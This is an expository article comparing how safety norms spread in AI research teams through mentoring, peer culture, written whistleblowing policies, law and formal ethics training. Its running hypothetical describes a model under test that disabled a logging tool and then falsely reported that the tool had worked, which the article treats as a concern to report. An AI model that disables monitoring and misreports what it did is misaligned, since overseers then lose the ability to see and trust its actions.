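# How safety norms spread inside AI research teams: mentoring, peer culture and formal training compared

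## What a safety norm is and how a researcher can learn one

A safety norm in an AI research team is a shared expectation about what members should do when a system or a result could cause harm. Members reinforce it by approving or disapproving of what others do. AI companies expect their researchers to report concerns, test systems for dangerous behaviour and sometimes withhold results. Researchers can learn these expectations formally, through written policy, onboarding sessions and courses, or informally, from mentors and colleagues and by seeing what happens to other people. Sociologists and educators have studied both ways of learning among scientists for decades, but mostly in universities and mostly on research integrity, and they have studied AI companies far less.

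Suppose a researcher is in the first month of a job when a routine test of a new model gives a worrying result. In a few of several hundred runs, the model switched off a logging tool and then reported that the tool had worked. The test may be faulty. The release is ten days away. The staff handbook includes a request to report safety concerns, the supervisor is travelling, and the colleague at the next desk says this test always gives odd results. How does the newcomer know what to do?

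### Rule, private value and norm

The line in the handbook is a rule, which someone wrote and someone can change. The newcomer's conviction that one ought to speak up is a private value, which the newcomer would keep after moving to another company. A norm depends on other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a norm provided they believe that others in the group follow it and that others think one ought to. If everyone in the newcomer's team praises reporting but nobody seems to do it, the first belief is missing. The second is missing if people file reports because a form requires it and roll their eyes at anyone who takes the form seriously.

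Safety norms differ from private values, and the difference affects what people do. In experiments that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews, people's own views of what is right often failed to predict their behavior, while their beliefs about what others think is right often did better. So even a team of conscientious people can keep quiet about safety concerns if each of them thinks the others would rather not hear them.

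Psychologists make a similar distinction between descriptive norms (what most people do) and injunctive norms (what most people approve of). *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) reports an experiment that separated the two in a hospital parking garage. The experimenters put a handbill under the windscreen wiper of every car and watched whether 139 returning visitors threw it on the ground. When the experimenters had covered the floor with rubbish beforehand, 41% of visitors littered, compared with 11% when they had cleaned it. In some trials, a stranger working for the experimenters first dropped a handbill in plain view, which drew the visitor's attention to the floor. In those trials, 54% littered on the dirty floor and 6% on the clean one. Visitors presumably disapproved of littering equally throughout, since the experimenters had changed only the signs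 of what people in that garage do. Dropping a handbill doesn't put anyone's career at risk, so the size of the effect does not carry over to a laboratory. But the newcomer with the odd test result is also looking for signs of what people there do, and the colleague's remark provides one.

### Three norms that AI teams try to establish

Reporting concerns means telling someone who can act on them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a written rule on this from the safety framework of xAI, the developer of the Grok models, under which employees may report noncompliance anonymously, with protection from retaliation. Reporting becomes a norm once staff expect their colleagues to use the channel and to think well of anyone who does.

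Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system fail or behave harmfully, to find its faults before others do. For example, an engineer might spend the week before a release trying to get a model to help with a computer break-in. Red-teaming is a norm on a team when teammates consider that week well spent.

Publication restraint means delaying, trimming or withholding a paper, code or model because its release could cause harm. A team that finds a way around a model's safeguards might describe the weakness in a paper but leave out the prompts that exploit it.

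Newcomers can see some of these norms in practice more often than others. Colleagues may red-team every week, but a serious concern may come up only once in several years and be handled partly in private. Beliefs about what happens to people who report concerns can therefore rest on a single case, or on a rumour of one.

### Six routes, and what each would predict

The sociologist Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, described the norms of science as "transmitted by precept and example and reenforced by sanctions". Precept covers policies and courses, example covers mentors and colleagues, and sanctions cover how others treat people who speak up or stay silent. A company can also hire people who already hold the norm. Each of these routes would leave different evidence if it were the main way the norm spread.

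| Route | What should happen if this route does most of the work |
|---|---|
| Selection at hiring | Newcomers act like long-serving staff from the first week, and later training changes little. |
| Written policy | Behaviour shifts in all teams at about the date of a new policy, and most among staff who know the text. |
| Course | People who have taken the course act differently from comparable colleagues still waiting for a place, whatever their team. |
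| Mentor | Newcomers in the same team differ according to who supervised them, and keep their habits when they move. |
| Colleagues | Newcomers drift towards the habits of their team, and drift again when they change teams. |
| Watching how others are treated | Reporting rises or falls soon after a visible case, with no change in policy or staff. |

All these routes operate at once in a real company, so their effects are hard to tell apart. Selection causes the most trouble because it can look like teaching. If staff who signed up for an optional safety course report twice as many concerns as staff who did not, the course may have taught them to, or the people who signed up may have been those who already cared. A difference that comes from who joined a group, rather than from what the group learned, is called a selection effect. Mentoring has the same problem, since careful newcomers may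 seek out careful supervisors. The cleanest remedy is to choose at random who gets the course or the mentor first.

*What Is Ethical Research?* (Christensen, Freese and Miguel, 2019) emphasises informal learning among scientists in general. It says that many graduate students never receive formal training in the norms of science and instead pick them up from an adviser, other faculty and fellow students, much as they pick up tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pass on by working together and cannot fully write down. It adds that students can learn bad lessons the same way. This is the judgement of three experienced social scientists who never took a course in these norms themselves, and they offer no measurements to support it. Their account also shows only that informal learning is common, not whether a good course would work better.

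### Why scientists profess one thing and do another

Merton named four norms of science. Universalism means judging a claim by impersonal standards, whoever makes it. Communism, which later writers call communality, means that findings belong to the whole community and scientists must share them. Disinterestedness means putting the truth ahead of personal gain, and organised scepticism means scrutinising every claim. Merton inferred these norms from what scientists wrote about their work and what made them indignant, and nobody had counted how often scientists followed them.

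Two of the AI safety norms fit this list well. Red-teaming applies organised scepticism to one's own product, and reporting a concern often applies it to somebody else's. Publication restraint fits badly, because Merton called secrecy the antithesis of communality. He observed that scientists condemn the suppression of a discovery even when there is no ulterior motive. His example was Henry Cavendish, who kept important discoveries to himself and earned admiration mixed with disapproval. A researcher who joins an AI company straight from a doctorate may well bring this older norm along, and it conflicts with any request to hold a result back.

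Three decades after Merton, Ian Mitroff studied how scientists talk about their own conduct. *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974) covers 42 prominent scientists who studied the lunar rocks, over three and a half years of Apollo missions. Mitroff reports in *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research* that virtually all of them laughed at the idea of the dispassionate, unbiased observer. They also defended their partisanship. One argued that without biased scientists many sides of an argument would never get a hearing, and another said that nobody presses on against long odds without commitment to an idea. Mitroff conceded that many of these reasons might be rationalisations, but he took them seriously as the working rules of practising scientists.

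From this material Mitroff drew up a list of counter-norms, one for each accepted norm. In the version reproduced in the course notes *Scientific norms and counter-norms*, the counter-norm to communism allows scientists to control what becomes of their discoveries and makes secrecy "a necessary moral act". On this account, people who don't practice the norm they profess may be following another norm with its own defenders, rather than being weak or hypocritical. An AI team could easily have such a pair of norms. A newcomer might be told to "report anything worrying" at onboarding, then hear "do not hold up a release over a glitch" from a colleague at the next desk.

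Melissa Anderson, Brian Martinson and Raymond De Vries measured the gap in *Normative dissonance in science* (2007), a survey of 3,247 early- and mid-career scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health. About half of those approached responded. The survey used six pairs of norms and counter-norms: Merton's four, plus self-government versus administration and quality versus quantity of research. Respondents rated how far each item should describe scientists' behaviour, how far it described their own, and how far it described what scientists typically do. According to Christensen and colleagues, roughly 90% backed the norms over the counter-norms, and some 60–70% said their own behaviour leaned the same way. Only 5–10% thought other scientists mainly followed the norms, while 60–75% thought they mainly followed the counter-norms.

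The large gap in the 2007 survey between scientists' answers about themselves and their answers about their peers has two possible readings. Christensen and colleagues lean towards believing the answers about others. Economists who study bribery ask firm owners what firms like theirs pay, because few owners will admit to paying bribes themselves, and scientists may be just as reluctant to admit their own lapses. The opposite reading is pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what their peers do or think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet the landlords estimated that only half of other landlords would. In the *Survey of open science practices and attitudes in the social sciences*, scholars likewise consistently underestimated how many colleagues in their discipline had posted data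 or code online. That comparison also depends on self-reports, though posting data is more concrete than being disinterested, and harder to misreport.

A newcomer who believes that colleagues keep quiet has a reason to keep quiet too, whichever reading is right. But the team's leader needs to know which is right before deciding whether to publish how often people report problems. If people underestimate that number, publishing it should help. If they estimate it correctly and it is low, publishing it could make things worse, as the litter on the garage floor did.

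Mentors have the same split view. *Adherence to norms and counter-norms* (Gilmore, 2024) cites a study by Kardash and Edwards of 63 undergraduate science interns and their faculty mentors. The mentors endorsed Merton's norms more strongly than the interns did, but still believed that scientists' actual behaviour reflected the counter-norms more. An intern could learn the norms from such a mentor, become disillusioned about whether scientists follow them, or both.

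The 2007 survey found less adherence to the norms in competitive fields, and less among staff of for-profit firms than among academics. Commercial AI research is both competitive and for profit, so its gap might be wider. The survey's figures do not transfer to AI safety, though, because it covered openness and self-interest but not safety. A researcher who withheld a dangerous result would even score poorly on its item about sharing findings openly. The difference between academics and company staff may also be partly a selection effect, if people who care less about open science are more willing to leave universities.

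### The ladder of outcomes

Studies of how people learn norms measure very different things and often call all of them success. It helps to place each result on a ladder with four rungs:

1. Knowledge: the newcomer can name the person who receives safety concerns.
2. Attitude: the newcomer agrees that researchers should report such things.
3. Choice in a test case: the newcomer reads a written story about an odd test result and picks the answer "report it".
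4. Behaviour at work: the newcomer has a real result, ten days before a release, and reports it.

Success on one rung is weak evidence about the rung above. LaPiere's 1934 report, as recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found widespread anti-Chinese attitudes in the United States alongside tolerant behaviour, so people can behave better than their attitudes suggest. Closer to AI, *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a controlled study by McNamara and colleagues with 63 students and 105 professional software developers. The study found no evidence that the ethics code of the ACM, a large computing association, influenced their decisions in test cases. That counts against the written-policy route on the third rung, at least for a general code that no employer enforces. Self-reports, such as the scientists' ratings of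 their own behaviour in 2007, concern the fourth rung but deserve less weight than a record of what people did.

### What researchers know about AI companies

The broadest review is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which covers 161 empirical studies published up to August 2025. "Responsible AI" is a wider subject than safety and includes fairness, privacy and explainability. The studies most often used interviews (106 studies, with 27 participants on average), while 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher observes and questions people as they work, and only two ran controlled experiments. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States, and nine included anyone from Asia. Deng and colleagues conclude that practitioners have become more aware of responsible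 AI but often still lack the training and organisational support to carry it out. The studies are good evidence about these obstacles, but interviews are much weaker evidence about whether people learned a practice from mentors, peers or formal training, since few people can reliably say where they got a habit.

Company documents are another source, and outsiders have begun to score them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave xAI's framework 75% for speak-up culture based on two sentences, one promising the anonymous reporting described above and the other confirming that staff may report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. It also noted that the framework gave little detail. Such a score grades the written rule and cannot show whether anyone has used the channel or what happened to those who did.

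The remaining evidence comes from staff who go public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", whose signatories included current and former employees of leading AI companies. Such people can describe first-hand how a company responded to a concern. But they are far from a random sample of its staff, so their accounts show what can happen but give little evidence of how often it does.

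Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of the routes inside an AI company, for example by starting some newcomers with a course and others with a trained mentor. The closest evidence comes from universities, especially from evaluations of responsible conduct of research (RCR) training, the ethics instruction that research funders and universities require of scientists. These studies mostly cover students and academics, whose supervisors are seldom waiting on their work to release a product.

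## Writing the policy and introducing new staff to it

Newcomers often first learn a company's safety norms from a written policy. Whoever writes it has to decide which concerns count, whom to protect and who receives reports. The writer also has to decide whether staff can report anonymously, how soon they get an answer, when they may go outside the company and what happens to anyone who retaliates against them. These decisions determine what the newcomer with the odd test result could do in the ten days before the release.

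Two leading AI developers have published their whistleblowing policies. OpenAI published a three-page policy in October 2024 and replaced it with a 13-page one on 12 January 2026. Anthropic published a policy on reporting breaches of its own safety rules in December 2025, gave staff a new version in February 2026 and posted that version publicly on 24 March (Anthropic, 2026). According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies twice a year, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published full policies by June 2026.

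### Which concerns count

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, including intentional breaches of AI safety policy. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. The listed examples include gaps in red-teaming, weak safeguards against known risks, and noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

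Anthropic's policy covers much less. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI companies to publish such policies, reviewed the first version in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). AIWI found that it applies only to suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Separate policies, which Anthropic had not published, deal with other misconduct.

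The newcomer's test result fits easily into OpenAI's definition but is harder to classify at Anthropic. A model switching off a logging tool does not breach the RSP, although a colleague ignoring the result might. Anthropic's transparency page (Anthropic, 2026) describes two other channels for staff, an alert system for emergencies involving harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. The 2026 update also added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. This should help newcomers most, because they are the least able to judge whether something unusual is a breach.

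A policy tied to another document changes whenever that document does. Anthropic released versions 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between late February and late May 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Most of the changes were small, but version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause development unilaterally, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes. A decision to continue training a model might therefore have been a reportable breach in January but not in March. Anthropic logs its changes and published long explanations for dropping the commitment, but its staff still have to keep up with each new version.

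### Who receives the report

OpenAI wants staff to raise safety concerns first during normal research, launch work and safety discussions, because judging these concerns takes a lot of context. Anyone who is unsure or uncomfortable, or who feels unheard, can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, an anonymous channel that Compliance runs. Compliance consults subject experts and can take the matter to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

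Anthropic sends reports to its Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about that officer to the company's president. The officer will understand a technical report quickly, but the officer's duties under the RSP, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, have included approving decisions to train or deploy models. A report that a release broke the rules could therefore go to the person who approved it. OpenAI's Compliance team does not have this problem, though it depends on experts who may have worked on the release. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) also criticizes OpenAI for not showing how independent the team is from its legal department, HR and executives.

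Complaints about the most senior people are the hardest to route. The Future of Life Institute gave the March 2026 version of Anthropic's policy no points for a separate channel for reports about senior executives. Meta is still drafting a procedure for reporting AI risks, under which all reports would end up with a governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. A researcher who thinks the Chief AI Officer is rushing a release might hesitate to use that procedure.

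### Protection, anonymity and deadlines

OpenAI's policy applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. People who report a concern need only a reasonable belief, so they are still protected if they make an honest mistake. Anthropic wrote its policy for employees and board members, but AIWI reads it as also letting research partners and outside evaluators use the reporting channel.

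Both companies accept anonymous reports. OpenAI can exchange messages with an anonymous reporter through the Integrity Line, and it promises that it cannot use metadata to identify them. Anthropic uses an outside reporting service, NAVEX. But no software can hide a reporter whose information identifies them, such as a newcomer who reports on logs that only they have seen.

OpenAI's policy sets deadlines for handling reports of misconduct but not AI safety concerns. For misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. It may also check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing certain kinds of case. For safety concerns, Compliance promises to tell the reporter when its review is over but sets no date. Nothing in the policy entitles the newcomer to an answer before the release. AIWI welcomed the deadlines as an answer to its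 earlier criticism, and the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI full marks for them in its index, without mentioning that they don't cover safety concerns. Anthropic scored zero on deadlines in the same index, which gives zero wherever its researchers find no information.

The two parts of OpenAI's policy also provide for different kinds of inquiry. In a misconduct case, an investigator tries to establish whether someone broke a rule. In a safety case, reviewers ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation. The difference makes sense because colleagues can disagree about a risk without anyone having done wrong, and they might raise fewer doubts if every doubt led to an investigation. The drawback is that someone who reports a concern may learn that the decision went through the proper process but never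 learn whether the concern was justified.

In another passage, OpenAI asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." An experienced researcher may find that sensible, but a newcomer who already suspects the test was faulty could take it as a reason to keep quiet, even though OpenAI encourages early reports elsewhere in the policy.

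### Going outside the company, and punishment for retaliation

OpenAI's staff may report to any outside authority, including regulators, Congress and the California Attorney General, without telling the company first. They have less freedom to talk to journalists. When it announced the policy, OpenAI stressed that confidentiality agreements still bar current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic full marks for telling staff about external reporting, but none for protecting those who go to the media as a last resort. Anthropic's RSP has, however, included a promise not to use non-disparagement agreements (contracts that forbid criticism of the company) in ways that discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

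Under OpenAI's policy, retaliation includes dismissal, demotion and harassment, as well as subtler treatment such as deliberately isolating someone. Anyone who retaliates can be disciplined and may lose their job. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its policy, then unpublished, also set out penalties for retaliation. Isolation is hard to prove, since a manager can usually find another reason for leaving someone out of a meeting. Because OpenAI's policy names it, a newcomer can recognise it and point to the rule.

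### What the policies ask of managers

OpenAI expects its managers to listen thoughtfully, take concerns seriously, pass them on promptly through the right channels and make it safe for people to speak up. The policy includes no other duties specific to managers, and OpenAI does not explain how managers should learn to carry these out. AIWI's summary of Anthropic's policy lists no separate duty for managers.

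Neither policy appears to require training. OpenAI's has no training clause, and the Future of Life Institute gave both companies zero for training on their whistleblowing systems. Of the nine companies in its index, only Meta scored any points for training, and it received full marks. A zero is weak evidence, because a company may train its staff without disclosing it. Still, both companies published their policies without explaining how staff learn to use them.

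### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

The index also draws on a questionnaire in which companies describe policies that outsiders cannot read. In the November 2025 round, the Future of Life Institute asked 16 questions about whistleblowing. OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind answered at least some of them, while the Chinese developer Z.ai declined. Anthropic had not yet published its policy.

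| Question | OpenAI | xAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of concern covered, out of 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Groups protected from retaliation, out of 6 | 2 | No answer | 6 | 6 |
| Technical protection for anonymous reporters | Yes | Not specified | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for disclosure outside the company | Full | Reports to a regulator only | Full | Full |
| Deadlines for responding | None | None | No answer | Acknowledgement in 7 days, updates in 30, outcome in 90 |
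| Forms of retaliation named, out of 7 | General ban | None | No answer | 7 |
| Contract clauses that could deter disclosure | Limit public disclosure only | No answer | None | Limit public disclosure only |

xAI's policy covered only concerns about breaking the law. A researcher there who was pressured to drop a safety test could not rely on the policy unless the pressure was also illegal. OpenAI's policy covered such pressure, but OpenAI did not tick the option for concerns about misleading outsiders about what a system can do.

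Companies filled in the questionnaire themselves, and some of their answers go further than their documents. Asked about protection for outside disclosure, with journalists and civil-society groups named as examples, OpenAI chose "full", but its note on the answer mentions only government agencies. Google DeepMind answered that its policy was public and pointed to Google's code of conduct, but the Future of Life Institute concluded that the company had no public whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind's strong answers on deadlines and retaliation are therefore hard for outsiders to check.

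OpenAI's answers had changed by the summer 2026 round. It had previously reported no deadlines, but now reported that it acknowledges reports within seven days and gives updates within 30. The number of protected groups rose from two to five, leaving out only former employees. The January policy explains much of this. Outside pressure may have helped. AIWI had sent the company 13 recommendations and counted eight that the new policy at least partly met. But OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so outsiders can't tell how much difference they made.

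### Why scores for the same company disagree

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies, including their speak-up culture. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for anonymous reporting and related commitments. Microsoft and xAI scored 75%, OpenAI 25%, and most of the rest 10% or less.

The Future of Life Institute ranked some of the same companies very differently in 2026. On its 29 criteria for whistleblowing policies, xAI averaged 1.0 out of 10 and OpenAI 5.4. Most of the disagreement probably comes from the graders reading different documents. The framework study marked OpenAI down for not committing to non-retaliation, which OpenAI does in a separate policy. xAI scored high in that study for two sentences on reporting, but it had little else that would meet a longer list of criteria. Careful graders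 can also miss provisions. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI no points for letting investigators exchange messages with anonymous reporters, although OpenAI's policy explicitly provides for this. A reader judging a company should start from its documents and use either score as a guide to what to look for in them.

The framework study also scored risk culture, or whether a framework makes attention to risk part of ordinary work. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. The chipmaker Nvidia scored highest, with 75%, for regular safety drills, interviews with engineers about early signs of risk, and a commitment to build awareness of risk into daily work. Anthropic and xAI each scored 50%, Anthropic partly for compulsory security training and xAI partly for saying it may survey employees about future developments in AI. Nvidia's drills stand out because staff practise a response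 instead of only reading about one. As with speak-up culture, though, the scores cover only written commitments.

### Whether staff know the policy

A policy can guide only people who know it exists. The most direct evidence that some staff lack this knowledge comes from AIWI, which interviewed current and former staff of frontier AI companies for the campaign it launched in July 2025. It reported that many did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One felt poorly informed about the procedures and uncomfortable asking about them. Another expected that using an official channel would bring subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal. The interviews can't be used to estimate how many staff lack this knowledge, because AIWI gives no sample size and does not explain how it found these people. People unhappy with their employer may also be more willing to talk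 to a whistleblowing organisation, and AIWI's campaign benefits from such findings.

The discomfort about asking deserves attention even if it is rare. An employee who asks where to find the reporting form may seem to be planning a report. If the company shows everyone the form in their first week, knowing about it doesn't suggest that an employee plans to use it.

An Anthropic employee gave a more positive account in a public online discussion before the company released its policy. When asked how the anonymous channel worked, he remembered that it existed and guessed that it had an internal shortcut link, but could not recall the name. He searched the list of links beginning with "rsp-", found the right one, and added a few alternative names to help the next person find it. The link led to a two-page policy, which linked to an outside reporting platform that staff could also reach from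 a private device or after leaving the company.

He also said that he would not normally use the form. He would post the concern in the most suitable internal chat channel, as colleagues occasionally did when they wanted to check something, and he was confident that the company would welcome more serious reports too. He is only one person, and he knew the RSP well and trusted his employer, so a newcomer would probably have more trouble finding the form. But his account suggests that the formal and informal routes may fit together, with staff learning how to raise concerns informally by watching colleagues use the chat, and turning to the document when that fails.

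### What new staff hear in their first weeks

No frontier developer appears to have published details of its safety onboarding, such as how long the sessions last, who leads them or what new researchers practise. Published documents contain only hints. For example, Anthropic has compulsory security training, and in October 2024 it described plans to educate employees about insider risk (the danger that someone on the staff steals or leaks secrets) and encourage them to report it.

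Security training can conflict with safety reporting. A newcomer may learn in the same week that leaking information is a serious offence and that raising concerns is a duty. OpenAI's policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct a few pages before it explains the right to report to outside authorities. A new researcher may not be able to tell the two apart as a lawyer could, and may decide that silence is safer. Onboarding could address this with worked examples that show who may see the logs of an unusual test, whether the newcomer may describe them to a regulator, and whom to ask first.

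*Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a guide for companies from the law firm Debevoise, lists training among the steps to consider as internal complaints and outside reports about AI become more likely. Training designed to limit a company's legal exposure may well differ from training designed to bring problems to light early. The first kind could fully achieve its aim and still leave new staff with no idea whether an odd test result is worth mentioning.

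### What the law requires

California has the most specific law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect at the beginning of 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, it protects a "covered employee" from retaliation for telling the authorities that a developer's work creates a catastrophic risk serious enough to put the public in specific and substantial danger, or that the developer has violated the act. Developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. Illinois's SB 315 has matching provisions.

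AIWI lists further duties under SB 53, including quarterly reports to officers and directors on whistleblowing, and a yearly notice to employees about their rights. It found no explicit commitment to these duties, or to the monthly updates, in OpenAI's January 2026 policy, though it accepted that the company might carry them out anyway. The yearly notice is the law's closest equivalent to compulsory safety onboarding, but companies can meet the requirement by sending an email, even if nobody reads it.

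According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the act also allows a large developer to be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. An employee who reports that the developer broke a promise in its framework may therefore be reporting a violation of the law and be protected for doing so.

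The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers more people, protecting former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and shareholders as well as current staff. It requires companies to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. It also protects people who go public in limited circumstances, for instance when they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. Article 87 of the EU AI Act applies the directive to reports of violations of that act. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code includes telling workers about the whistleblowing policy every year as an example of a healthy risk culture.

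AIWI points out that OpenAI put its promise to get people's consent before revealing that they reported a concern in the EU appendix to its policy. Two OpenAI researchers on the same project, one in Dublin and one in San Francisco, therefore have different written assurances.

New York relies on section 740 of its Labor Law, which applies to all employers, not only AI companies. It protects employees, former employees and independent contractors who tell a supervisor or public body about something they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

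The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would create one, but Congress had not passed it when AIWI reviewed the law in January 2026. The Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty* that an existing financial reform law, the Dodd-Frank Act, protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission, so it does not protect employees who follow company advice and report only internally.

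AIWI cites two figures to show how much this matters. About 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, as had 95% of the people in the retaliation cases the SEC documented. The second figure doesn't by itself show that internal reporting is risky, because if most whistleblowers start inside the company, most victims of retaliation will have started there too, however safe the internal channel is. The gap between 75% and 95% may mean that internal reporting carries extra risk, but the two figures describe different groups, and neither includes the many employees who raised a problem, saw it fixed and never contacted the SEC.

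### How many people SB 53 should cover

The most disputed part of SB 53 is the term "covered employee", which means staff responsible for dealing with critical safety risks. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* describes the act as protecting only "certain" AI whistleblowers. The newcomer who tests models probably qualifies, but an engineer who maintains the logging tool and notices that it was off may not, and contractors are not employees. Yet people outside the safety team may be the first to see a problem and may feel less pressure to defend the team's earlier decisions. AIWI praised OpenAI for apparently opening its anonymous channel to all staff and urged other companies to do the same.

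There is a reasonable case for the narrower scope. Anonymous investigations and monthly updates take time, and a channel open to everyone may fill up with workplace disputes unrelated to catastrophic risk. People whose job is to assess such risks are also better placed to recognise a real one. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code already protects other employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law to the government or a superior.

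That leaves out people who see a danger that breaks no law, and there may be many such dangers with a technology this new. The argument about cost is much stronger for the reporting channel than for the ban on retaliation, because investigating reports from every employee takes staff and money, while leaving an employee unpunished costs a company very little. California could keep the special channel for safety staff and still extend the protection to everyone.

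But wider coverage would not help the newcomer much at this stage. The law protects people once they have something serious to report. A few strange runs out of several hundred are not yet a specific and substantial danger, and nobody has clearly broken a rule. For now, whether the newcomer mentions the result depends on the company's own policy and on what they have learned from their supervisor and the colleague at the next desk about how people use it.

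## Formal training and what it changes

A written policy can name the person who receives safety concerns, and a course can have new staff practise writing to that person. AI companies have published almost nothing about what their courses achieve. Universities have a much longer record because many American scientists have had to take training in the responsible conduct of research (RCR) for more than three decades. On average, these courses raise scores on tests of ethical knowledge and, to a lesser extent, ethical judgement, but there is little evidence that they change what researchers do.

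### How the training became compulsory

Hicks's *Ethics Training in Science* traces the American requirement for ethics training to several prominent misconduct scandals in the late 1980s, after which policymakers began to push for formal instruction. In 1989 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) required it for all graduate students and postdoctoral fellows on its National Research Service Awards. According to the National Academies' *Integrity in Scientific Research* (2002), many institutions started a programme only because of this rule.

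Courses in the responsible conduct of research (RCR) usually cover research on people and animals, authorship, intellectual property, relations between mentors and students, and data handling. These topics are not very close to AI safety problems such as a model switching off a logging tool, but RCR courses and safety training share an aim. Both try to get junior researchers to notice a problem and deal with it when it would be easier to carry on.

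### How to read an effect size

Evaluators usually report a standardised effect size, d. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average). Suppose untrained researchers average 60 points on a test of ethical decisions, trained researchers average 64, and the standard deviation in both groups is 10. Then d = (64 − 60) / 10 = 0.4.

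The effect size d is easier to understand as the chance that a randomly chosen trained person scores higher than a randomly chosen untrained one. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve, this chance is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For d = 0.4, it is Φ(0.28), or about 61%, compared with 50% for a course that has no effect. The untrained person still scores higher in nearly four out of ten pairs.

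Mumford (2017), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Responsible Conduct of Research Training*, treats values of d below 0.4 as little effect, 0.4 to 0.8 as some effect and above 0.8 as a sizeable effect. These labels don't measure the quality of the study. Many evaluations have no untrained group and only test the same people before and after the course. In those studies, d also reflects everything else that affected scores between the tests, including practice from taking the first one.

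### What the pooled results show

Researchers have averaged the results of the separate evaluations in several meta-analyses. Mumford co-wrote the first large one for the sciences, published in 2009. It covered 26 evaluations with 3,041 participants, most of them in doctoral programmes, and the average effect was 0.42, which Mumford calls weak but beneficial. The evaluations typically used general tests of moral reasoning such as the Defining Issues Test, in which participants read dilemmas and rank the considerations that matter most. Participants score well if they put principles ahead of self-interest or convention. Some evaluations had control groups, and others only compared scores before and after training.

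A 2017 meta-analysis by an overlapping group of researchers was much larger, with 66 studies of 106 courses and 10,069 participants. Its most useful results are the separate averages for different outcomes. Knowledge rose by 0.78 standard deviations, moral reasoning by 0.39 and moral judgement by only 0.25. If one trained and one untrained person were picked at random, the trained person would score higher about 71% of the time on knowledge and 57% on judgement. The effect therefore shrinks between knowledge and judgement, well before the outcomes reach behaviour at work.

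A stricter meta-analysis by another team in 2022 included only 13 of those 66 studies and excluded 36 because they did not concern RCR training. It covered 30 studies in total, with 75 effect sizes. The average effect size was 0.55 in peer-reviewed studies and 0.50 in unpublished ones, which is some reassurance that journals had not simply left out the failures. For judgement, however, there were signs that three studies were missing, and correcting for them gave an estimate of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.50).

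The 2022 team also reported relatively large gains in "behaviour", but the category included planned behaviour and people's confidence that they could act well. One of the studies counted careless answering of a questionnaire as a behavioural measure. Nobody observed how the participants behaved in a laboratory.

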